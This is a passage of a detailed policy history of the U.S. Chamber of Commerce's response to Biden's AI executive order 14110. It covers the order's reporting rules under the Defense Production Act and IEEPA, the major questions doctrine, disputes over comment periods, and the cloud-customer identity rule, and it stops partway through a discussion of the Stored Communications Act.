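# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response to President Biden's AI executive order (EO 14110)

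## What the order required, and what the Chamber wanted before it

Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) was President Joe Biden's main order on artificial intelligence. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and it remained in force until President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. It gave federal agencies many tasks, from writing safety guidelines to hiring AI specialists, and told the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest AI models and the computers that train them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, gave the order qualified approval the day he signed it. By then, the Chamber had already spent a year arguing with the White House about AI rules. Whether its stance hardened as agencies carried out the order, as a common account holds, depends partly on that earlier position.

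### An order addressed to agencies

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can set priorities and deadlines and tell agencies how to use powers they already hold. It cannot appropriate money or repeal a statute, and any duty it leads to for a private company must be based on a law passed by Congress or on the Constitution. A later president can revoke it by signing another order.

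The order itself, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), states most of these limits. Agencies had to follow existing law and stay within available funds, and the order gave no one a right to sue the government under it. Its definition of "agency" also excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Biden encouraged but did not instruct to act.

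Most of the order consists of assignments with due dates. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to produce guidelines for developing and testing AI systems. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. A new White House AI Council, made up of a chair and 28 other named officials, was to coordinate the work. AGORA, an online catalogue of AI laws and policies, lists the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) as applying primarily to the government and not to the private sector.

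That is a fair description of the order as a whole, but some of its details mattered to businesses. Section 4.3, for example, directed officials to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. It imposed nothing on those owners in October 2023, but it started a process that could end in regulation.

### Section 4.2 and its two legal bases

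The order came closest to regulating companies directly in section 4.2, which had two parts resting on two different statutes.

The first part used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses in many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating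 powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for its users.

These companies had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training runs, including how they protected the runs from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers needed to copy the model) and how they secured them. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers search for flaws and dangerous behavior. NIST was to write guidance for those tests, and until it did, companies had to report any testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Separately, any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence,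 location and total computing power.

Biden's order left the exact technical conditions to the Commerce Department and set interim ones until the department defined its own. The interim conditions were based on the number of operations, the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

| What triggered a report | Legal basis | Interim condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI model | DPA | More than 10^26 operations in training |
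| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | DPA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | DPA | Machines in one data center, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI |
| A foreign customer's training run on a U.S. cloud service | IEEPA | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that meets the conditions in the row above |

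A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of that maximum. The order defined a dual-use foundation model by its dangerous capabilities, but the interim test for most models measured only computation, so a developer that used more than 10^26 operations had to report regardless of its model's capabilities.

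The second part of section 4.2 used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president control dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency. The emergency dated from 2015 and concerned malicious cyber activity. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose, also within 90 days, regulations for infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, the companies that rent out computing power and storage over the internet. A provider would have to report any foreign customer that used its service to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber use. The report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The provider would also have to refuse service to foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information. A further proposal, due within 180 days, would require resellers to verify their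 foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, payment details and internet addresses.

The two legal bases have different requirements, so an objection to one does not apply to the other. IEEPA requires a declared emergency and a foreign element, which is why the cloud rules covered only foreign customers. On the day he signed the order, Biden reported the cloud rules to the Speaker of the House as additional emergency measures, in a letter that did not mention the developers' reports. The DPA requires a connection to national defense but no declared emergency. The order made that connection by presenting the developers' reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Whether the DPA permits standing reports of this kind came into dispute in 2024.

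The instructions to the Commerce Department differed too. It had to "require" reports from AI developers and cluster owners, but for cloud providers it had to "propose regulations", which meant publishing a draft rule and taking written public comments before the rule could bind anyone.

### The Chamber and C_TEC

The Chamber has members in every sector of the economy. Some build AI systems, and many more, including banks, insurers and manufacturers, buy them. Its Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC) handles technology policy. In 2019, C_TEC published a set of AI principles and started an AI working group, which had more than 160 member companies by June 2023, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told two senators.

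Few of those companies would ever train a model near 10^26 operations. AI law would affect most of them as users, when they used AI to screen job applicants or price insurance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) addressed both groups in its June 2023 comments on AI accountability to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. It argued that developers should not be able to shift all responsibility onto "deployers", the businesses that put a system to use, if those businesses had followed the instructions. It also warned that audits can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that deployers would bear the cost.

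### The case for federal regulation

In 2022 the Chamber set up a commission on AI policy led by former members of Congress John Delaney, a Democrat, and Mike Ferguson, a Republican. The other commissioners came from universities, think tanks and companies, including IBM, Salesforce and Bank of America. The commission heard more than 87 witnesses and published its conclusions in March 2023 in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation* (2023). A key finding was that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy" and could diminish individual rights. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Calls for AI Regulation* (2023) described the report as a departure from the Chamber's usual anti-regulatory stance.

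The commission wanted government to start from existing law. Agencies would apply the statutes they already enforced, such as those on credit or employment discrimination, and lawmakers would fill gaps where AI did something those statutes did not cover. New rules would depend on risk. Companies would have to carry out impact assessments for AI that affected areas such as housing, education, employment, health care or legal rights, to determine whether each use was high-risk. High-risk uses would face legal safeguards and disclosure requirements before launch, while voluntary standards would be enough for other uses. The commissioners opposed mandatory third-party audits, arguing that no agreed standards for auditing AI existed, and they advised against broad bans.

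The commission also recommended that laws address the applications and outcomes of AI, "not the technologies themselves". Section 4.2 of the order instead applied its DPA duties to models based on the computation used to train them, before anyone had put them to use. The Chamber's existing framework therefore had no obvious place for a compute threshold, but it did not oppose disclosure as such. The commission had written that some mandatory disclosure was necessary because regulators might otherwise be unable to tell whether an AI system broke existing law.

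It is less clear how far the report spoke for the Chamber. Its title page attributes the contents only to the commission. In its press release, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) praised the report as a roadmap but softened the key finding to a warning against failure to "smartly regulate" AI. In its June comments to NTIA, the Chamber said it had itself advocated the risk-based, gap-filling approach. It did not repeat the call for compulsory impact assessments, and asked instead for a voluntary framework. It did say that developers should have to give deployers adequate instructions, and that a developer of higher-risk systems might issue a certificate stating the standards it held itself to.

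In its June comments, the Chamber also supported limited federal regulation of AI, but it wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law before any AI legislation. The privacy law had to override state privacy laws, because the Chamber regarded fifty different sets of rules as a burden on companies and consumers.

Before the order, the Chamber said little about the dangers that section 4.2 addressed. In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for views on national priorities for AI, including its national security risks. In its reply that July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) offered to take part in discussions with officials and urged them to promote industry-led cybersecurity standards abroad. It neither proposed nor argued against having developers of large models report to the government.

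### The dispute over the AI Bill of Rights

The Chamber's main dispute with the Biden administration in this period was over the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper OSTP released in October 2022. The *Blueprint* set out five nonbinding principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

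Jordan Crenshaw, a C_TEC vice president, responded the same day that some of the recommendations could "handcuff" American competitiveness if policymakers turned them into rules, and that the definition of "automated systems" was broad enough to cover basic computing (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). The Chamber preferred voluntary frameworks like the one NIST was then developing. Two weeks later, Tom Quaadman, C_TEC's executive vice president, sent OSTP's director a longer list of objections (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). Quaadman wrote that OSTP had not consulted openly and that its only formal request for information had dealt with biometrics. He also called it "pointless" to give outside evaluators, including journalists, unfiltered access to AI systems when no standards for evaluation existed.

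The Chamber and the White House disagreed less on substance than this suggests. The Chamber's commission drew on the Blueprint five months later, when it recommended telling people that an automated system was in use and explaining the result. The Chamber objected most persistently to the process and to the prospect that agencies would treat the paper as law. In February 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) filed Freedom of Information Act requests with six agencies, including the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Business Lobby Targets White House AI Ethics Proposal* (2023), the Chamber wanted to know who had helped write the Blueprint and which businesses they had consulted.

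By August the administration had promised an executive order on AI, and civil society groups were pressing Biden to use it to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients. Crenshaw told Axios that making it binding would hurt competitiveness and contradict what the White House had said at the Blueprint's launch. On 17 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) announced two more information requests, to OSTP and to the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Quaadman said that none of the six earlier requests had received an adequate answer, and that agencies applying the Blueprint as policy raised "significant legal and practical issues". Purchasing mattered because a condition in federal contracts would reach every company that sold to the government, without a vote in Congress.

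In its June comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agreed with four federal enforcement bodies that many existing laws already allowed the necessary oversight of AI. It did not object to agency power in general, but it wanted regulators to stay "within the contours of the congressional authority they are afforded". It also complained that so many agencies were asking for comments on AI at once that businesses could not tell whether anyone was coordinating them.

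In a letter to Congress on 14 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) made nine requests. The first was for a new assistant secretary of commerce for emerging technology, who would coordinate AI policy across the government and remove overlapping rules. The second was for an inventory of the laws that already applied to AI, with public comment, to identify gaps. Others concerned research funding, worker training, visas for skilled immigrants and more resources for the patent office. EO 14110 shared some of these aims, such as attracting foreign AI talent, but it placed coordination in a White House council and directed the Commerce Department to begin requiring reports from AI developers within 90 days.

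## The first response and the early filings, October 2023 to April 2024

Tom Quaadman, the head of C_TEC, issued the Chamber's response on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the order. The statement appears in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI EO Timeline* (2023), which also offered a timeline for carrying out the order. Quaadman began by writing that competition with China in AI was so fierce that it was unclear which country would lead. He argued that the United States therefore had to lead in creating a "risk-based AI regulatory and policy framework" backed by industry standards. He called the order "a step towards achieving that goal" but added that "more work needs to be done".

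In its statement, the Chamber praised three priorities: attracting highly skilled workers, providing more resources for coordination within the government, and developing standards faster. It had already asked Congress for help with the first two in September and had long favored NIST's voluntary frameworks.

Quaadman then turned to what the release called "substantive and process problems". He said the process problem was that short, overlapping deadlines for agencies would leave too little time for outside comment, leading to "ill-informed rulemaking" and making agencies cooperate less well. His substantive concern was legal authority. Agencies such as the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) "should not view this as a license to do as they please", he said, and had to stay within the mandates Congress had given them and follow the major questions doctrine, a Supreme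 Court rule about the limits of agency power.

Quaadman did not mention the Defense Production Act, the reports that AI developers would have to file, or the rules for cloud providers. The Chamber's first response, like its July comments, therefore contained no objection to the duties in section 4.2, though this is not evidence that the Chamber supported them.

Some news reports gave a different impression of the statement. Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order* quoted the warning to agencies but left out the reference to the CFPB. FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* attributed a milder warning to Quaadman, that agencies had to "abide by Supreme Court rulings", and did not mention the major questions doctrine. Its headline also said that the groups feared the order "could crush innovation", a claim that does not appear in the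 Chamber's release.

### Crenshaw's post and interview

On 2 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) published a short post by Jordan Crenshaw, by then a senior vice president of C_TEC. Crenshaw listed the same three priorities and the same two concerns, using the milder wording that FedScoop had attributed to Quaadman. The post was slightly warmer than the statement. It noted that Chamber staff had attended the signing ceremony, and called it "encouraging" that the order included several priorities of the Chamber's AI commission.

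In an interview for Roll Call's *Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI*, published on 7 November, Crenshaw said the order would produce as many as 90 requests for public comment and that, with short comment periods, "we might get comment overload". Businesses with too many requests to track could miss the chance to comment on something important.

The figure of 90 was probably an upper limit. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist who opposed the order, told a House subcommittee that he had counted 136 deliverables in it, including eleven proposed regulations, 32 guidance documents and seventeen reports. If agencies had sought comments on all of these, they would have made 60 requests, and they could also have asked for comments on the order's other projects and plans. Even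 a total much lower than 90 would have meant a lot of work for a trade association that wanted to answer most of the requests.

Crenshaw also told Roll Call that the FTC, the CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) had already exceeded their authority and might use the order to justify continuing. Crenshaw cited the FTC's work on possible rules for commercial surveillance and data security, which could apply across the whole economy, as an example. Crenshaw argued that such rules could violate the major questions doctrine unless Congress clearly granted the agency new power.

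### What the major questions doctrine could reach

The doctrine concerns how courts read the laws that give agencies their powers. Its main case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), about the Clean Power Plan, an Obama administration climate rule. To get existing power plants to shift how they generated electricity, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on a section of the Clean Air Act that required it to identify the "best system of emission reduction". Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) explains that the Court found this language too general to authorize such a large change. An agency that claims power over matters of vast economic and political significance must point to "clear congressional authorization".

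A court must therefore decide whether the question is "major" and, if so, whether Congress clearly gave the agency power over it. Neither test is precise. Ritter (2024), in *Elephants in Mouseholes*, notes that a majority of the Court formally embraced the doctrine for the first time in the EPA case, and asks what makes a question major or an authorization clear. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested some signs of a major question, such as an effect on a significant portion of the economy or billions of dollars in private spending. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that Congress often writes broad laws so that expert agencies can respond to new and big problems. Her objection applies especially to AI, because most of the relevant laws predate it.

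Crenshaw's example fits the doctrine well, because an FTC rule on data practices across the economy would affect a great many companies and would have to rest on general language in an old statute. But a court would be judging the FTC's rule, not Biden's order. According to its text in the Federal Register (2023), the order only "encouraged" the FTC to consider using its existing powers, including its power to make rules, and the CFPB and the FHFA to consider having the companies they regulate check lending models for bias. Roll Call overstated this when it reported that the order directed the three agencies to draw up regulations. Chilson thought the difference between encouraging and directing mattered little in practice, because the president nominates the FTC's commissioners and presidential encouragement "will usually drive results".

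The Chamber had a recent reason to single out the CFPB. On 8 September 2023, seven weeks before the order, a federal district court in Texas ruled for the Chamber and its co-plaintiffs in a case about the CFPB's examination manual. The bureau had updated the manual to treat discrimination as an "unfair" practice under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law. According to Jones Day's *Federal Court Rejects CFPB's Novel Use*, the court held that the bureau's power over unfair practices did not cover discrimination, and that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The court also found the bureau's funding unconstitutional. The National Law Review explained that the court added its ruling on the bureau's power, which rested on the major questions doctrine, as a second ground in case the Supreme Court disagreed about the funding. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of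 Commerce v. CFPB* records that the court threw out the update and barred the bureau from using it against Chamber members.

This ruling would have made it risky for the CFPB to use its power over unfair practices to police bias in AI lending models. It would have mattered much less if the bureau had relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in which Congress expressly banned discrimination in lending. The ruling's effect therefore depended on which law an agency used, and in October 2023 no agency had yet used any to carry out this part of the order.

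Section 4.2 was a more immediate target because its reporting duties for developers were mandatory and it cited the Defense Production Act (DPA) only in general terms. Chilson argued that the DPA could not support those duties. A defender of the section could reply that reports from a handful of developers are not a matter of vast economic significance. Quaadman and Crenshaw did not raise the issue in their first responses.

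The doctrine was of little use against most of the rest of the order. Chilson, who considered section 4.2 unlawful, wrote that the order was on its strongest legal ground where it dealt with the government's own use of AI. Brookings also thought the Court would have difficulty interfering with government purchasing. Reports and voluntary guidance impose no duties, so they usually involve no claim of power for a court to reject. They can still affect companies indirectly. Chilson pointed out that the FTC has used published best practices to judge whether a company acted unfairly, and that courts could adopt NIST's testing standards when deciding whether a company was negligent.

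Quaadman's statement was consistent with these limits because it warned agencies about what they might do next but did not call the order itself unlawful. The warning was not specific to AI; Joseffer (2026), president of the Chamber's Litigation Center, writes that the Chamber has fought agencies' attempts to take over legislative power for nearly 50 years.

### Other trade groups on the same day

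Most technology trade groups praised the order. TechNet, which represents technology executives, was among the warmest, saying the order would strengthen American leadership in AI and listing no objections. The Business Roundtable (2023), an association of chief executives from many industries, thanked the administration for its "focus on this important issue" and asked officials to work closely with business, but did not assess any part of the order. BSA (2023), a software industry group, welcomed the order and wanted Congress to go further, for example by requiring companies that develop or use high-risk AI to assess it for bias.

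NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, rejected the order outright. NetChoice's *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order* called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" that used concerns about AI to expand the president's power over the economy.

The Chamber's position was closest to that of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which also supported the order in general but objected to different parts of it. SIIA addressed the reporting duties that Quaadman had left out. It was pleased that the government's review of large models focused on serious risks, but it thought the requirements for companies were "not well calibrated to those risks" and would impede innovation. It also opposed Biden's decision to encourage the FTC to look at competition in AI, saying this would weaken American technological leadership. The Chamber's objection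 to the FTC was about legal authority. The Chamber also objected to the comment deadlines, which SIIA's statement did not mention.

These statements don't reliably show what individual companies thought. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) reported that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice and to groups that had welcomed the order.

### The dispute over comment periods

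The complaint about time soon applied to a specific case, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on the federal government's own use of AI. Biden had given OMB, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, 150 days to issue the guidance. OMB published a notice of its draft on 3 November and accepted comments until 5 December.

On 14 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and nine other associations asked OMB for at least 60 more days to comment on the draft. They wrote that it raised many connected questions, and that OMB was also taking comments until 27 November on changes to FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use. Several federal purchasing rules were open for comment too, and the holidays were approaching. TechNet, BSA and SIIA also signed the letter, so the request was not a sign of hostility to the order.

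OMB refused to extend the comment deadline to early February 2024. The final guidance was due on 28 March, so the extension would have left OMB 54 days instead of 114 to consider the comments and finish the document.

The administration had reasons to keep to its schedule. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that Biden thought the government had responded too late to the risks of social media. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled him saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Safety and security tasks had the earliest deadlines. An election was also a year away, and a new president could revoke the order. When asked whether the election could affect the work, an OMB official said the office aimed to finish the guidance in early 2024 and was already working with agencies, according to Washington Technology's *On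 the heels of Biden's executive order, agencies get White House directive* (2023).

The guidance was also overdue. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in December 2023 that there was still no government-wide guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI, and warned in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that agencies could not manage AI consistently without it. OMB had missed a deadline for this guidance set by a 2020 law, according to a report on GAO's findings by the California broadcaster KION. Another 60 days would have lengthened a delay that began well before Biden signed the order.

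Agencies largely kept to the timetable. In April 2024 the White House said they had met every deadline so far, according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 6 month mark* (2024). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) later examined thirteen of the order's requirements that were due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them. This resolved the doubt about whether agencies could work so fast, but not the Chamber's complaint that fast work would be less well informed.

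### What the Chamber asked of OMB

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) submitted its comments on 5 December, the deadline, in a letter signed by Michael Richards, a policy director at C_TEC. Richards wrote that the Chamber could give only limited feedback because it had been refused more time. The letter supported government use of AI, and most of its requests would have narrowed the draft or tied it to existing rules.

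OMB's draft called for agencies to publish an inventory of all their AI uses each year. Richards argued that this might be impractical and that the inventories should cover only high-risk uses. OMB was not entirely free to decide what they covered, because the order based them on a law, the Advancing American AI Act.

The Chamber also feared that the term "rights-impacting" would cover government AI uses that were not high-risk, so agencies would spend effort on them and modernize their technology more slowly. Biden had told OMB to set minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, including public consultation, checks for discrimination, notice, and human review of adverse decisions. A narrow definition would reduce the burden on agencies but leave more people without these safeguards if an agency misjudged the risk.

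According to the order, some of these safeguards came from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Crenshaw had warned in August against making the *Blueprint* binding, but Biden told OMB to make parts of it binding on agencies. In its December letter, the Chamber did not mention the *Blueprint*. It accepted that there would be safeguards and argued about which uses they should cover.

Richards also wanted OMB to align the guidance with federal purchasing rules and NIST's risk management framework, use internationally accepted definitions, and let agencies waive safeguards that would expose sensitive information. Richards repeated the Chamber's earlier point that there were no professional standards for auditing algorithms. Because the draft set no timelines for agencies' impact assessments, tests and independent evaluations, Richards asked OMB to add them, warning that purchases could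 stall while agencies waited for one step to finish.

### Congress, open models and procurement

Two days later, on 7 December, Quaadman took the complaint to Congress in a letter to the leaders of the House Oversight Committee and its technology subcommittee (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). The subcommittee had held a hearing on White House AI policy the day before. Its chair, Nancy Mace, doubted at the hearing that agencies would meet the timetable (Akin Gump, *House Oversight and Accountability Committee's Cybersecurity, Information Technology and Government Innovation Subcommittee*, 2023). The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023) listed insufficient industry input among its main conclusions.

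The Chamber used the hearing to make a modest request rather than attack the order before a sympathetic audience. Its letter (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023) asked Congress to use its oversight powers to make sure that businesses and others had time to comment. Most of the rest of the letter was about how AI could help replace obsolete government computer systems. For the same hearing, NetChoice's *Biden's AI Red Tape Wishlist Gets Congressional Oversight* repeated that the order put American innovation at risk.

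The next dispute over a deadline was with NTIA. Biden had asked for a report on the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models whose weights are widely available, which lets others run and modify them. NTIA (2024) requested comments to use in that report. It published the request on 26 February 2024, and comments were due on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulatory Update*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce again asked for 60 more days in its *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024), which three other groups signed. NTIA also refused.

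In comments filed five months after the order, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) defended open models. It argued that access to a model's weights lets outsiders find and fix flaws, and that open technology helps smaller developers. It wanted NTIA to focus on "marginal risk", the danger an open model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, and it objected to using computation as a measure of risk. To limit what NTIA might do, the Chamber relied on one of the order's central definitions, that of a dual-use foundation model. It called keeping this definition "critically important" because it feared that a broader one could burden researchers and developers whose models fell short of that level.

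The Chamber repeated its complaint about NTIA's comment period in a May letter to another House subcommittee (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). It also accused NTIA of promoting "regulatory overreach", but this concerned broadband rules at the Federal Communications Commission. On AI, the Chamber asked only for further opportunities to comment.

OMB published its next request, on how agencies should buy AI, on 29 March 2024 and allowed 30 days for comments. In its response, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted Quaadman's October sentence about short, overlapping timelines and said that it could again offer only limited feedback. It had now made this complaint about guidance for agencies, a report to the president and a request for information. None of these regulated private companies, although Quaadman had originally warned of ill-informed rulemaking. Guidance on purchasing could still affect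 any company that sold AI to the government.

The procurement comments were more detailed than the December letter to OMB. The Chamber opposed government requests for specific training data from vendors. It argued that purchasing officials could not work through such data, that the data would not explain a model's outputs, and that data sets and weights were trade secrets. It said vendors could instead document a system's intended uses, known misuses and risks, and test their models against existing safety standards, while agencies would assess their own planned use. The Chamber also praised the order's emphasis on hiring skilled public servants.

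The Chamber supported an appeals process for people who said an agency's AI had treated them unfairly, provided that they appealed to the agency and not to the vendor. Without one, it wrote, the public would lose an "essential capability to protect their rights". Biden had told OMB to include a similar requirement for human consideration and remedies for people affected by adverse decisions in its guidance on agencies' own use of AI.

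## Reporting to the Commerce Department, January to October 2024

Commerce Department officials defended the reporting duties in section 4.2 before any company had to comply. At a House hearing on 13 December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, said that Biden's use of the Defense Production Act (DPA) "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the department, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Khan's description fit the order, which required AI developers to file reports but not to wait for approval. His description did not settle whether the DPA let the government demand those reports.

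### The dispute over the DPA

Opposition grew as the first deadline, 28 January, approached. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* described a campaign by the tech lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against the reporting duties. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who had worked on AI legislation with the Senate's Democratic leader, told Politico, "There's not a national emergency". In December, he had told reporters that he did not question Biden's intentions but wanted Congress to pass a law instead.

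The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, sued on 26 January for records explaining why the administration had used the DPA (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach*, 2024). NetChoice had complained more generally about presidential power on the day Biden signed the order.

Chilson set out the critics' case in detail at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in March. He argued that Congress passed the DPA to ensure the government could get the goods and services it needs for defense. Presidents typically use it to move government contracts to the front of the manufacturing line, and sometimes to pay for more production capacity. Section 4.2 did neither, and it covered companies that might have no government contracts. Chilson also argued that the DPA is an emergency power and that AI, which researchers had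 been developing for decades, was not an emergency. At the same hearing, Nancy Mace called this use of the law "quite frankly, illegal" and said that 20 state attorneys general agreed.

The argument based on defense production is stronger than the one based on an emergency. Section 705 of the DPA, which Chilson thought was the most relevant part, lets the president require "any person" to provide reports that are "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, and it does not require an emergency. But the reports must serve the act's purposes, so the government had to connect them to defense production.

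The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of both reporting rules, made that connection in its September draft rule for developers (Federal Register, 2024). BIS wrote that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know who was building such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defense work. This reasoning works well for questions about who is developing models and who owns the necessary computers, but is more strained for tests of whether a commercial model could help someone make a biological weapon. BIS said those test results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter such dangers.

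Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had given a shorter justification in June, when Representative Jay Obernolte asked her how the DPA could apply to companies outside the defense supply chain. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), Raimondo conceded that "it's not tanks and missiles" but pointed to AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones as the technology of the modern world.

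The Chamber appears to have stayed out of this dispute. In March 2020, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for its view on using the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the coronavirus pandemic. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) replied that the act was "no panacea" and that Congress had designed it around defense products, but the Chamber supported some uses, such as action against hoarding and price gouging. The letter did not cover the government's power to demand reports.

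The Chamber could have used the major questions doctrine, which Quaadman had cited in October 2023, to challenge section 4.2. Lawfare later argued that Congress clearly authorized some kinds of compulsion in the DPA, but that under the doctrine a demand is harder to defend the further it is from priority access to existing products.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposed rule for cloud providers, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. The rule was based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, not the Defense Production Act, and combined instructions from two presidents. EO 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose that U.S. cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. EO 14110 extended those checks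 to the customers of foreign resellers and added the reports on AI training.

Under the draft, every provider would need a customer identification program. Providers would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. They would keep the records for two years after the account was last used or closed. A provider could apply for an exemption if it already had a program to deter abuse of its services.

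Providers would also have to tell BIS when they knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer could use their service to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. BIS left the exact technical conditions for later. It defined a "training run" as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, a definition broad enough to include fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Violations could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

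BIS allowed 91 days for comments, about three times as long as OMB and NTIA had given. On the last day, 29 April, the Chamber's Cyber, Space, and National Security Division submitted a longer and much more critical letter than C_TEC's earlier filings on the order. Voci (2024), a vice president there, and Christopher Roberti, a senior vice president, made six main recommendations, only one of which was about the AI reports.

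They urged the government to "revise or rescind" EO 13984 and asked BIS to write separate rules for that order and EO 14110, because both were large and complex and needed proper consultation. They did not ask Biden to withdraw EO 14110.

Most of the letter argued that identity checks would burden honest customers without stopping skilled attackers, who could give false details or use stolen credentials to pass as Americans. Voci and Roberti wrote that small providers would struggle with the cost. They also feared that European regulators, already suspicious of the U.S. government's access to data held by American cloud companies, would respond by shutting those companies out. Voci and Roberti preferred security programs that detect and stop abuse. If BIS insisted on identity checks, they wanted it to limit them to customers from "countries of concern", or at least to exempt allies and major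 trading partners.

Since January 2021, the Chamber had been warning that such checks would hurt American cloud companies in Europe. Its most sweeping demand of 2024, the repeal of an executive order, therefore targeted a policy it had opposed long before EO 14110. So the letter is poor evidence that the Chamber's view of Biden's order hardened as agencies carried it out.

### The objections to AI reports

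Voci and Roberti objected to the part of the rule that came from EO 14110. They wrote that the AI reports had "legal, technical, and policy defects" and asked BIS to modify them.

The legal objection concerned the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law that restricts when companies that store or process data for others may disclose their customers' records. A provider can disclose records in response to lawful process, such as a court order, with the customer's consent, or in a few other narrow circumstances. The proposed rule would have required providers to send the government information about customers routinely, without a separate legal order for each one. Voci and Roberti thought that none of the exceptions seemed to apply, so a provider might have to break either the rule or the privacy law.

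This argument was narrower than the one critics were making about the DPA. Voci and Roberti asked the Commerce Department to explain how the rule fit with the privacy law and to give providers assurances about the rule's legal basis, but they did not dispute the president's power under IEEPA. Providers might have avoided any conflict with the privacy law by making consent a condition of service, although some foreign customers might then have gone elsewhere.

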